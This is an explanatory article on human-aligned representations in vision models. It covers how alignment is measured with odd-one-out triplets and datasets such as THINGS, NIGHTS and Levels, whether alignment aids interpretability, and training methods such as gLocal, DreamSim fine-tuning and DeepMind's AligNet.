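# Do human-aligned representations make AI systems easier to understand and more useful to people?

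## What is a human-aligned representation, and how is it measured?

A human-aligned representation is an internal encoding in a machine-learning model whose pattern of similarities agrees with people's judgments of which things are alike. The idea has roots in cognitive science, where psychologists have spent decades mapping how people organise concepts, and in neuroscience, where researchers compare activity across brains. Machine-learning researchers apply it to neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules and often handle images and text well but fail in ways a person would not. Some researchers argue that a network whose encoding matched the human pattern would be easier to understand, and they expect it to be more useful for tasks such as recommending films or finding past patients who resemble a doctor's current patient.

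*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey by more than thirty researchers, uses "representational alignment" to mean the degree of agreement between the internal representations of two systems, which can be people, monkeys or machines. Measuring it between a model and a person requires a way to extract a representation from the model, a way to infer one from the person, and a rule for comparing the two.

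### Representations and their geometry

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the photograph, also called an embedding. In ViT-B, an image model often used in this research, the list has 768 numbers. Just as two numbers locate a point on a map, these 768 numbers locate the photograph in a 768-dimensional space, so researchers can measure the distance between any two photographs. The pattern of distances or similarities among all the items in a set is the model's representational geometry.

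To compute the similarity of two items, researchers usually multiply their vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives the dot product. Many then divide by the lengths of both vectors to get the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Distances between the same photographs can be compared across models, even though the lists themselves can't be compared entry by entry. Another model may have 1,152 entries where ViT-B has 768, and the fifth entry in one has no counterpart in the other. Distances also affect how a model generalizes to new cases, because the readout, the part that turns a representation into an output such as a class or a ranking, tends to give nearby points similar outputs. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found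 that an ordinary ViT-B places lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs share texture, colour or background. If such a model has one lizard as its only example of "animal", it may well be more likely to apply the label to a fern than to a dog.

### Inferring a map of the mind

Psychologists can't read a person's representation of a lizard directly as a list of numbers, so they infer the geometry of mental representations from behaviour. Their classic tool is multidimensional scaling, which owes much of its modern form to Roger Shepard's work in the early 1960s. *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (Shepard, 1980) describes a family of computer methods that use measurements of how similar, or how easily confused, two stimuli are to build a picture of psychological structure. Multidimensional scaling produces a map with one point per item. The program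 moves the points until the distances between them match the measured dissimilarities as closely as possible.

*Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* applies this method to 32 natural objects. Sixteen people searched for the odd object in arrays of their pictures. The search takes longer when two objects are more alike, so the experimenters used one divided by the response time as the distance between the objects in each of the 496 pairs. They then used scaling to place the objects on a flat map, where objects that are hard to tell apart at a glance sit close together.

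Such a map simplifies how people judge similarity. According to *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026), the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected distance models of similarity in 1977 because people's judgments depend on context and can be asymmetric. A may seem more like B than B seems like A, but the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

Researchers collect similarity judgments in several ways. They may ask people to rate how similar each pair is, for example from 0 to 10, or to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. They may also show three pictures and ask which one does not belong. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to prefer the three-picture task to ratings. Different people don't have to use a scale in the same way, and they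 only have to decide which pair is most similar, not how similar it is.

A choice of this kind is called a triplet judgment. The term also covers a variant in which a person sees a reference item and chooses which of two others is more similar to it. A single triplet judgment carries little information, and whether people pair two items depends partly on the third. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, give the example of a tomato. People might pair it with milk if the third picture is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. Averaging over many third items removes much of this effect. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* therefore defines the similarity of two images as the probability that people group them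 together as the third image varies.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) compares triplet choices with ratings and arrangements, and notes that triplet choices do not directly yield a table of pairwise similarities. Researchers have to estimate the similarities by fitting a model to the choices. Zheng and colleagues gave each object a list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjusted the lists to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. From about 1.45 million choices they obtained 49 dimensions, many of which a person could name.

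### The odd-one-out rule

The same task works on a model. Take its representations of the three pictures, find the most similar pair, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. People do not answer so mechanically, and researchers therefore often use a version that yields probabilities. In the form that Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, use, the chance of picking item *a* from the items *a*, *b* and *c* is

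P(a) = exp(S_bc / T) / ( exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T) )

Here S_bc is the similarity of *b* and *c*, exp is the exponential function, and T, the temperature, is a positive number that sets how strongly the choice depends on the similarities. The numerator contains only the pair that leaves *a* out, so the more similar *b* and *c* are, the more likely *a* is to be the odd one out.

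An invented example shows how a misplaced lizard turns into a wrong answer. Let T be 1, and let a model give these similarities to a lizard, a fern and a dog:

| Pair | Similarity S | exp(S) | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard–fern | 0.8 | 2.23 | dog | 0.44 |
| lizard–dog | 0.5 | 1.65 | fern | 0.32 |
| fern–dog | 0.2 | 1.22 | lizard | 0.24 |

The three exponentials add up to 5.10, and each probability is one exponential divided by that sum. The most likely pick is the dog, but most people would pick the fern, the only one of the three that is not an animal. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.1 raises the dog's probability to 0.95. Temperature changes how concentrated the probabilities are, but not which item is most likely, so correcting the answer requires changing the representation's geometry.

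Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's top choice matches the person's. A model that guessed at random would match on about one third of them. The measure captures something other than how well a model classifies images. Across the models in the 2022 comparison, Muttenthaler and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.099 between it and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification.

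### Correlating two tables of distances

Researchers analyze ratings and arrangements, which cover pairs directly, with representational similarity analysis. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues developed it in 2008 to compare electrode recordings from monkey brains with scans of human brains, which have no common unit. They showed monkeys and humans the same pictures and made a table for each, with a row and a column per picture and, in every cell, the distance between the responses to two pictures. They then correlated the two tables. This compares the geometry of the responses, so the original measurements don't need a common unit.

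The method is the same when one table comes from a neural network and the other from human judgments. In *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, the human table held the averaged judgments of 16 people on 92 images. It covered 4,186 different pairs, excluding the diagonal and the half of the table that mirrors the other.

Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs, so differences of scale don't affect it. It equals 1 when both tables put the pairs in the same order and −1 when one order reverses the other. Suppose people judge lizard and dog the most similar pair, then lizard and fern, then fern and dog. The model in the example swaps the top two pairs, so its rank correlation with people is 0.5. A real table has thousands of pairs, and combining them into one number can hide which pairs people and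 the model order differently.

### The noise ceiling

A model usually cannot get a perfect score, because people disagree. Nearly everyone gives the same answer for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but answers differ for a knife, a table and a candelabra, an example from the 2022 comparison. A model that gives one answer cannot match everyone when their answers differ. The noise ceiling is the best score a model can be expected to reach given this disagreement.

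To estimate the ceiling, Avitan and Golan used 1,000 triplets that 30 people had all judged. They compared each person's answer to each triplet with the majority answer of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues instead averaged the share of people who gave the most common answer to each triplet, which came to 67.3%. Guessing would score 33%, so a model that scores 50% is about halfway between chance and the ceiling. A model that reached the ceiling might still not represent things as people do, because the score measures only agreement on choices.

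The ceiling also depends on whether one measures consistency within a person or between people. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) showed some participants the same triplet twice, and they gave the same answer 86% of the time. Only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between, so memory may have inflated the figure. Even so, the gap between 86% and the roughly 68% agreement between people suggests that much of the "noise" is stable differences between people.

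### THINGS, NIGHTS and Levels

Most of the evidence on aligned vision models comes from three collections of human judgments. They cover different kinds of similarity, and a score on one cannot be converted into a score on another.

THINGS covers broad similarity between objects. Hebart and colleagues showed 12,340 people online three photographs at a time and asked them to pick the odd one out, collecting 4.70 million choices about 1,854 nameable objects. There are 1.06 billion possible triplets, so the choices cover less than half of one percent of them. They were still enough to build a map with 66 interpretable dimensions, such as how colourful or how animal-related an object is. The map predicts new choices with 64% accuracy, not far below the limit set by inconsistency in people's choices. Each object appears in only one photograph and the triplets are drawn at random, so most contain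 three very different objects. THINGS is therefore most informative about coarse-grained alignment, which is agreement with people about broad relations between categories. It also contains some finer detail, since the map predicted similarity ratings within categories better when it was built from more choices.

The NIGHTS dataset instead covers small visual differences between images of the same kind of thing. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) used an image generator to make triplets, each with a reference picture and two variants from one prompt, such as "an image of a" followed by a category. The variants differ in pose, perspective, colour or the number of items, and participants said which was more similar to the reference. To find quick judgments that everyone shares, the team started with 100,000 triplets and dropped each one as soon as a participant disagreed with the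 earlier votes. This left 20,019 triplets, with about seven votes each.

This filter makes NIGHTS scores look high. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is close to 100% because all the counted votes agreed on each remaining triplet. A model that scores 90% on NIGHTS has covered about the same share of the distance from chance to the ceiling as a model that scores 61% on THINGS. The filter also removes the triplets on which people disagreed.

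The Levels dataset tests several degrees of abstraction with one task, picking the odd one out of three images. Muttenthaler and colleagues collected it for the 2024 paper that describes the misplaced lizards, using ImageNet photographs and choices from 473 people. Coarse-grained triplets show images from three different categories. Fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, so they test fine-grained alignment, which is agreement about small differences within a category. Class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the experimenters recorded their response times as a sign of how unsure they were.

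The ceiling is 61.92% for coarse-grained triplets, 65.92% for fine-grained ones and 89.21% at class boundaries, where the answer is usually obvious. Models can exceed these ceilings, and some exceed the coarse-grained one. If four of five people pick the fern and one picks the dog, holding out each person in turn yields 80% agreement. But the paper scores models against the majority answer, so a model that picks the fern gets full credit for that triplet.

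### What a person may want to understand

Interpretability, how well a person can understand a model, covers several different wishes, and a human-like geometry helps with some more than with others.

A feature is a single pattern that a model has learned to detect, such as a wheel or a texture. Geometry gives only limited information about what a feature stands for, because rotating the whole cloud of points preserves every distance but turns each coordinate into a mixture of the old ones. Two models can therefore have exactly the same geometry even though only one has coordinates that a person could name.

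A system that explains or supports a decision by showing similar cases retrieves the items whose points lie nearest in its representation, so the geometry determines which cases the person sees. If the representation places lizards among ferns, a search that starts from a lizard returns ferns, and the user has to guess why.

The process that produces an output is distinct from both the output and the representations it uses. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and algorithms it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. They recommend similarity judgments for studying the middle level in both minds and machines. But that level includes algorithms as well as representations, and knowing what a system encodes isn't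 enough to know what it does with that information. Different procedures can also produce the same output, as in the 2023 survey's example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list.

### Alignment of representations and alignment of values

In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system acts in accordance with what people value. The common methods work on behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This kind of alignment neither requires a human-like geometry nor results from one. For example, a video service could group films just as its viewers would and still rank them by how long they keep people watching.

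In the 2023 survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues see a possible link between human-like representations and value alignment. They cite Andy Zou and colleagues, who looked for dimensions related to honesty inside language models and then adjusted the representations to make honest behaviour more frequent. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that human-like structure might provide a basis for such interventions. So far this is only a suggestion. THINGS, NIGHTS and Levels contain people's judgements of what looks alike, so they don't measure whether a model is aligned with what people want.

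## Why would human-aligned representations make a system easier to understand?

People explain things to one another more easily when they categorize things in similar ways, and some researchers expect the same between people and machines. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that how closely two agents' representations align affects how well they can communicate, understand each other's decisions and predict each other's actions. On this view, a doctor would find a diagnostic system easier to follow if it grouped patients roughly as doctors do.

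Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Training can make a model's representational geometry agree with people's similarity judgments.
2. People then recognise the model's features and the examples it treats as similar.
3. This recognition helps them make better decisions or choices.
4. What people recognise is also what drives the model's output.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a hypothetical system might classify photographs of skin lesions and show the doctor similar past cases. Training might correct its geometry for everyday objects, for which there are millions of human judgments, but not for lesions. There is good evidence of partial success on everyday objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that nine vision models matched people's triplet choices 48.0% of the time on average before training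 with a method called AligNet and 57.9% afterward.

Even with a human-like geometry, the doctor might not recognise the model's features, since distances alone don't determine what each feature stands for. Recognition might also not help, because two lesions can look alike to doctors but have different diagnoses. A past case that seems a perfect match would then suggest the wrong diagnosis. Or the past cases might be useful while the readout responds to something else, such as a ruler that clinicians tend to place beside suspicious lesions. The doctor would then decide well but be wrong about why the system output "malignant".

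### Alignment as communication

In the 2023 survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues connect representational alignment to research on conversation. On one account, speakers use words to create in listeners a representation like their own. Brain scans give this some support. Stephens and colleagues found in 2010 that activity in a listener's brain matched activity in the speaker's across many regions, but only when the listener understood the speaker. Other researchers found a match between adults and infants when they played together, but not when they played separately. Two other studies found that students learned more when their brain activity was closer to their teacher's.

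These are correlations, and understanding a story may make two brains respond alike rather than the reverse. Having similar brain activity during a story is also very different from agreeing on which photographs look similar. The findings make the analogy with machines plausible but do not test it.

The survey's view of interpretability differs a little from the four-step argument. Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguish three aims of alignment research: measuring how well two representations agree, increasing their agreement, and "bridging", which means translating them into a shared space. They describe much of interpretability research as bridging, because it maps a network's representation into a simpler space that researchers can understand. This need not change the network, so a person could learn to understand a model even if its representational geometry were very unlike a human's.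 If so, the argument for changing the model has to be that translation is easier or loses less information when the model's representations start out closer to people's.

The survey also counts training human-aligned concepts into a model as interpretability work, and cites DreamSim, the project behind the NIGHTS dataset, as an example. But it credits DreamSim with better retrieval of similar images, which is different from helping people understand the model.

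Sucholutsky and Griffiths turn the analogy into a model of learning, with a person as the teacher and an AI system as the student. The teacher looks at a new object and sends one bit of information saying which of two familiar objects it is closer to. The student has its own map of the familiar objects and rules out the half that lies closer to the other object. After several messages, only a small region is left. An ordinary label combines several such messages, since "tiger" means that the object is closer to tigers than to zebras, horses and everything else on the list. If the teacher's and student's maps differ, the student can rule out the half that contains the object.

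One might expect learning to improve steadily with alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths instead derive a U-shaped relationship, in which highly aligned and highly misaligned students both learn faster than those in between. The standard formula for a noisy one-bit message has the same shape. If a message is wrong with probability *p*, it carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is a full bit when *p* is 0 and also when *p* is 1, because a message that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right to anyone who knows to reverse it. At *p* = 0.1 it is about 0.53 bits, and at *p* = 0.5 it is zero. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 trained vision models on learning from a single example, they found the predicted U.

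This result is about how fast models learn, so it is poor evidence of how well people understand them. A model at the misaligned end of the U can learn quickly from human labels and still baffle the people who supply them. Sucholutsky and Griffiths nevertheless list interpretability, better generalization and robustness as benefits of human-like representations, and report no measurement of how well anyone understood a model. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, still found "surprisingly little work" comparing how interpretable the features of different vision models are, and measured this in six models.

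### Learning from a machine teacher

In the most direct experiment on alignment as communication, *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn more from a machine whose representation is closer to their own. In their task, items sit on a grid and each belongs to a category. Position on the grid serves as the representation, so neighbouring items are similar. The teacher is a program that has a label for every item. It finds the centre of each category on its own grid and reveals one labelled item per category. The student sees only these labels and guesses the rest.

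The experimenters varied the teacher's expertise and alignment separately. They lowered its expertise by giving it wrong labels for some items, and lowered its alignment by swapping items around so that the teacher and student had different grids.

Suppose a student has a six-by-six grid of items, with one category in each quarter, and gives each item the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. If the teacher has the same grid and reveals the label of the item in the middle of each quarter, the student gets the whole grid right. But if the teacher's grid is different, the item it chooses for the top-left quarter may lie in the outer corner of the student's grid. The innermost item of that quarter is then closer to the labelled items of two other quarters, so the student gets it wrong because the teacher's example, though correctly labelled, was a bad one for this student.

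In simulations with nearest-neighbour students, closer alignment between teacher and student always helped the students learn at a given error rate, as long as the teacher did not make too many errors. A well-aligned teacher that gave some wrong labels could teach better than a misaligned teacher that gave none.

The experiment with people had 480 participants, 20 in each of 24 conditions. Half the conditions used a grid of 36 blank cells. The others used 49 stick-figure dinosaurs, which differed in features such as neck length and were arranged by similarity. Categories filled either quarters or columns of the grid, and the teacher had one of six levels of alignment. Participants generally labelled more items correctly when the teacher was better aligned. The experimenters estimated that a teacher with no errors and an alignment of 0.3 led to about the same accuracy as one with a 40% error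 rate and an alignment of 0.8.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no participant had a teacher that made errors. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated the errors afterwards by changing some of the true labels at random and scoring the same answers again. The drop in scores is therefore largely arithmetic. With four categories and 40% of the labels changed, someone who had labelled 80% of the items correctly would score about 51% on average. Real students might notice a teacher's mistakes and stop trusting it, which would lower their scores further, or they might correct for the mistakes.

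The effect of alignment comes from people's answers, though it varied with the task. When categories filled columns, the correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs and 0.59 for the plain grid. A correlation of at least 0.59 would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Each correlation was calculated from only six averages, one per level of alignment. Many participants in the column conditions also did not label by nearest neighbour. Some filled in the grid with tile-like patterns, for example, so a teacher that assumed nearest-neighbour labelling was wrong about how these students labelled, even when it had the right grid.

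A machine usually serves many people, and the simulations are less encouraging for that case. When one teacher chose examples for a whole class of students with different grids, average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. The team also assigned 1,000 simulated students to teachers by both alignment and expertise. In a pool of unrelated students and teachers, this gave the same average accuracy, 39%, as sending everyone to the teacher with the fewest errors, although accuracy for the top tenth of students rose from 57% to 61%.

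For the four-step argument, the study is best read as support for the claim that a shared representation can help people do a task. Participants did not need to understand why the teacher chose an item, and the teacher's "representation" was a grid the experimenters had arranged, not a trained network's embedding.

### Matching concepts one by one

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a classifier that labels a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A common kind of explanation highlights the pixels that mattered most. But it highlights the same pixels whether the classifier responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness, so the user can't tell from them how the classifier will label a red bicycle. An explanation in terms of concepts could make this clear, provided each concept has the same meaning for the user and the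 machine.

Marconato and colleagues make this precise with a thought experiment in which a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept in their vocabulary, such as the colour or size of an object in a picture. The person turns one knob at a time and watches how the machine's concepts change. If they can work out which machine concept goes with which knob, they can give the two the same name. Alignment in this sense lets people use their own names for the machine's concepts.

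Write *H* for the person's concepts and *Z* for the machine's. In the simplest case, where the person's concepts can vary independently, the machine's concepts are aligned if each of them has the form

Z_j = μ_j( H_π(j), N_j )

Here π(j) is the number of the human concept that machine concept *j* tracks, N_j is random noise, and μ_j is the function that turns one into the other. Every human concept in the set must have at least one machine concept that tracks it. There are two further conditions:

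- As long as H_π(j) stays fixed, Z_j stays the same, even if somebody forces the other human concepts to change.
- As H_π(j) goes up, the average value of Z_j either always goes up or always goes down.

Suppose a person describes apples by their redness, on a scale from 0 to 10, and their diameter in centimetres. Here are three concepts that a machine might have, leaving out the noise:

| Machine concept | Tracks only one human concept | Moves in one direction | Fit to share a name |
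|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × redness | yes | yes | yes |
| redness + diameter | no | yes | no |
| (redness − 5)² | yes | no | no |

Doubling the scale is harmless because the person can still predict how the value will change if the apple is redder. If a concept adds redness and diameter, a higher value could mean a redder apple or just a bigger one. The squared concept depends only on redness, but it falls and then rises as the apple gets redder, so a value of 4 could mean a redness of 3 or 7.

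A representation can have this property without having a human-like geometry, and vice versa. Rotating the map of apples by 45 degrees would keep its geometry but mix redness with diameter in both coordinates. Multiplying redness by 100 would change the geometry, because redness would outweigh diameter in nearly every comparison, but both coordinates would still satisfy the definition. Evidence that training has improved a model's similarity judgments therefore does not by itself show that people can name its features.

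Marconato and colleagues give a reason to prefer a model with aligned concepts over translating a model without them. Suppose a person has 20 yes-or-no concepts, and the model contains the same information in scrambled form. Finding the translation could take up to 2²⁰ labelled examples, or about a million, because there may be no shortcut to checking every combination. If the model's concepts are already aligned, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of concepts, because changing each concept once is enough to find its counterpart. The million-example figure is a worst case, and real models may have enough structure for translation to need far fewer.

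Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts also avoid concept leakage, in which a concept with a familiar name contains information about something else. In one example, a model learns to represent the shape and size of a white figure on a black background, with full human labels for both. A second model then has to predict from those two concepts alone whether the figure is nearer the top right or the bottom left. It should do no better than chance, but such models can do better because the learned concepts also contain information about position. Someone who saw "shape" in an explanation would be misled about what the prediction depended on. The example also shows that training on human labels is not enough to produce alignment.

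Because the definition refers to one person's vocabulary, the same system can be interpretable to one user but not another. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which would mean nothing to most patients.

Marconato and colleagues warn that perfectly aligned concepts do not guarantee successful communication, because a person who is distracted, confused or overloaded with information can still misread an explanation that uses them. Perfect alignment is not strictly necessary either. People can converse without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and a system that judges whether apples are ripe needs to share the user's idea of red but not of blue. How much misalignment people can tolerate has to be tested with users, and the paper offers theorems rather than experiments.

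Aligned concepts can also mislead people if the machine doesn't represent how one affects another. A person knows that heating a piece of metal changes its colour. A machine might have one concept that tracks temperature and another that tracks colour, both perfectly aligned with the person's, but no causal link between them. If the machine were shown hotter metal, both concepts would change, as the person expects. But if someone raised the temperature concept inside the machine to find out what would happen if the metal were hotter, the colour concept would stay the same, contradicting what the person knows.

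Alignment is also separate from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The distinction matters most for tools that explain an already trained model by extracting concepts from it. Such a tool could report a skin lesion's colour, border and width, using those words exactly as a dermatologist would, even though the model based its diagnosis on a ruler in the photograph.

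## How are representations made more human-like, and what does it change?

Larger models don't automatically have more human-like representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found no relationship between a model's number of parameters and its odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS. The training data and training task mattered much more. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models and longer training reduced agreement with how people perceive distortions in pictures. *Aligned Machine* (2026) still found systematic differences between people's choices and the similarities that embedding models compute for text and images.

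Researchers who want representations with a human-like geometry train for it. The lightest method transforms the representations of a trained model, and the most thorough one retrains the whole network.

### Fitting a linear transformation

A linear transformation multiplies a model's representation by a matrix, so each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. ViT-B's representation has 768 numbers, so the matrix has 768 × 768, or 589,824, weights. To choose the weights, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the odd-one-out rule to the transformed representations and adjusted the matrix to make people's choices on THINGS as probable as possible. A penalty on large weights kept the matrix from fitting chance patterns in the data.

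Suppose a model describes each picture with two numbers, one for leafy texture and one for signs of an animal. A lizard gets (2, 1), a fern (2, 0) and a dog (0, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for lizard and fern but only 0.45 for lizard and dog, so the dog is the odd one out. A matrix that halves the first number and triples the second changes these similarities to 0.32 and 0.95. The fern is now the odd one out, as most people would say.

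The experimenters tested their matrices on THINGS objects that they had left out of the fitting. The best models, which were trained on images with text or on a very large private collection of photographs, matched people 60% to 61.5% of the time, against a ceiling of about 67%. The matrices also improved agreement with two datasets in which people had arranged pictures on a screen, so they had captured more than the habits of people doing one task.

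The method can only reweight and mix information the model already has. If neither number in the example depended on whether the picture showed an animal, no matrix could fix the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that concepts related to food and animals were easy to recover from the models, while those related to sports or royalty were harder. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that flexible fitted mappings can also hide real differences between two systems.

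### Preserving local structure

Halving the texture number makes two species of fern that differ only in texture harder to tell apart. The THINGS judgments do little to prevent this, because most triplets contain three very different objects.

*Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* measured the damage in CLIP, a model that learns to match photographs with captions. The experimenters found the photograph most similar to each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, before and after the transformation. It was the same photograph both times in only 12.2% of cases.

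Their solution, the "gLocal" transform, looks for a matrix W that makes the following sum as small as possible:

(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ · ‖W − cI‖²

- L_global is large when people's actual odd-one-out choices are improbable under the transformed representation.
- L_local is large when the transformation changes which ImageNet photographs are close to one another.
- The last term measures how far W is from cI, a matrix that multiplies every number by the same constant c and therefore leaves all cosine similarities unchanged.

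The settings α and λ determine how much each part counts. With this transform, 76.3% of the photographs kept their nearest neighbour, and almost all of the gain in human alignment remained. These are the results for one large version of CLIP:

| Test | Original | Fitted to human choices only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy on THINGS | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Classification from five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
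| Detecting images from an unfamiliar class | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

Two transforms with the same score on THINGS differ by 22 percentage points in how well a simple classifier can learn from them, so a human-alignment score alone is weak evidence that a representation is useful.

The gLocal gains were largest for broad classes. In one test, the classifier had to sort photographs into 13 broad categories, and the photographs came from subcategories missing from its training examples. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On a dataset of textures, it rose by less than half a percentage point, and for two other versions of CLIP it fell slightly. Models trained only on ImageNet improved on broad categories but hardly at all elsewhere, perhaps because they had never learned the concepts that people use to organise objects.

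The experimenters also fitted the transform to triplets with deliberately non-human answers. This either left the representation unchanged or made it much worse for other tasks, so the benefit seems to come from what people know about similarity rather than from the extra fitting itself.

### Fine-tuning on human triplets

Fine-tuning further trains an already trained network. It changes how the network processes an image, so it can bring out information that a matrix applied at the end could not recover. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the NIGHTS judgments to create DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. They kept the original weights fixed and trained small additional matrices inside the network, which worked better than adjusting every weight.

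The training loss for a triplet is

max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where d is a variant's cosine distance from the reference image. If the chosen variant is at distance 0.30 and the other at 0.32, the loss is 0.03, and training pulls the chosen one closer or pushes the other away. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the triplet has no further effect. Although all the training images were synthetic, DreamSim also worked on real photographs and found similar images better than earlier measures did.

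In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also helps with tasks other than judging similarity. They fine-tuned five vision models and a combination of three models on 13,900 NIGHTS triplets, then compared each with its original version.

The clearest gains were in counting and retrieval. The researchers estimated how many objects a picture contained from the most similar pictures with known counts, and the fine-tuned models had lower errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. When matching customers' snapshots of clothes to shop photographs, the combined model's first result was correct 23.4% of the time, up from 13.5%. The researchers also used the models to find three labelled examples similar to a new image and gave these to OpenFlamingo, a model that handles both images and text. OpenFlamingo classified images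 more accurately with examples chosen by the fine-tuned models. This was true even for scans of diabetic eye disease, although nobody had supplied similarity judgments for medical images.

For tasks that require a prediction at every point in an image, the results depended on the model. Sundaram and colleagues tested DINO and its successor DINOv2, which both learn from unlabelled images. Across object outlining and depth estimation, DINO improved on 27 of 28 measures and DINOv2 on 16. DINOv2's original training data included some of the test datasets, which may have left less room for improvement.

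Accuracy at ordinary classification fell in 35 of 42 comparisons across seven standard datasets of natural images. DINOv2's accuracy in recognising pet breeds, for example, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that NIGHTS training weakens distinctions between categories that look alike. Two breeds of dog in the same pose may look more similar to people than one breed in two poses, but a breed classifier needs images of the same breed to be closer together.

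The choice of human judgments mattered too. When the team replaced NIGHTS with the same number of THINGS triplets, counting and retrieval got worse than with no fine-tuning. People judging THINGS may group a football with a tennis racket, and that kind of similarity doesn't help a model find a particular shirt. More training was not always better. Clothing retrieval improved quickly at first, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, but stayed above its starting level.

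Introducing human judgments earlier may avoid some of the losses. In *Beginning With You*, Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025) used NIGHTS triplets to set a CLIP model's starting weights, then trained it on captioned photographs. They report improvements across 29 benchmarks that test image classification without task-specific training. Sundaram and colleagues trained a classifier for each dataset, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Another option is to train on class labels and human triplets together, as researchers have done for decision support.

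### How AligNet works

Google DeepMind's AligNet, which *Nature* published in November 2025, retrains whole networks to match people's broad judgments of similarity. The THINGS judgments cover too few photographs to retrain a network on them directly. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, explain that a powerful model would fit those few images too closely and forget much of what it had learned. AligNet therefore uses the human data to build a model that can judge as many photographs as needed in place of people.

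The first step is to make this stand-in, called the teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues took SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on images and text, kept it fixed and fitted a linear transformation to THINGS. As in the gLocal transform, a penalty discouraged changes to the original similarities. But gLocal was trained to predict individual answers, which are partly chance because people often disagree. For the teacher, the team first used a statistical model of all the choices to estimate how likely people were to give each answer, then trained the transformation to reproduce these probabilities. The teacher matched people's choices on held-out THINGS triplets 61.7% of the time.

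Next, the teacher processed the ImageNet training photographs, and an algorithm sorted them into clusters of similar images that roughly matched broad categories. The team drew millions of triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Most triplets therefore contain two related photographs, whereas three drawn at random would often have little in common.

The teacher then gave every triplet a "soft" label, which assigns a probability to each of the three possible answers instead of naming one. A soft label also shows how close the decision was.

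In the last step, called distillation, a second model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. This model is the student, and all of its weights can change. If *p* is the teacher's probability for an answer and *q* is the student's, the loss for a triplet is the sum of

p · log(p / q)

over the three answers. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Take the earlier model that gave probabilities of 0.24 for the lizard, 0.32 for the fern and 0.44 for the dog, and suppose that a teacher gives 0.05, 0.80 and 0.15. The loss is about 0.49, and most of the pressure is to raise the probability of the fern. The only way to do this is to move the lizard closer to the dog or the fern away from both. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their original values, to protect the fine distinctions it has already learned.

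No person judged any of these triplets, so the student models can learn the teacher model's mistakes. To check for this, the team asked people about cases where an AligNet model and an unaligned comparison model disagreed. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model.

### Closer agreement with people

The effect was largest for the coarse-grained triplets in the Levels dataset:

| Type of triplet | Before AligNet | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
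|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine-grained | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Class boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

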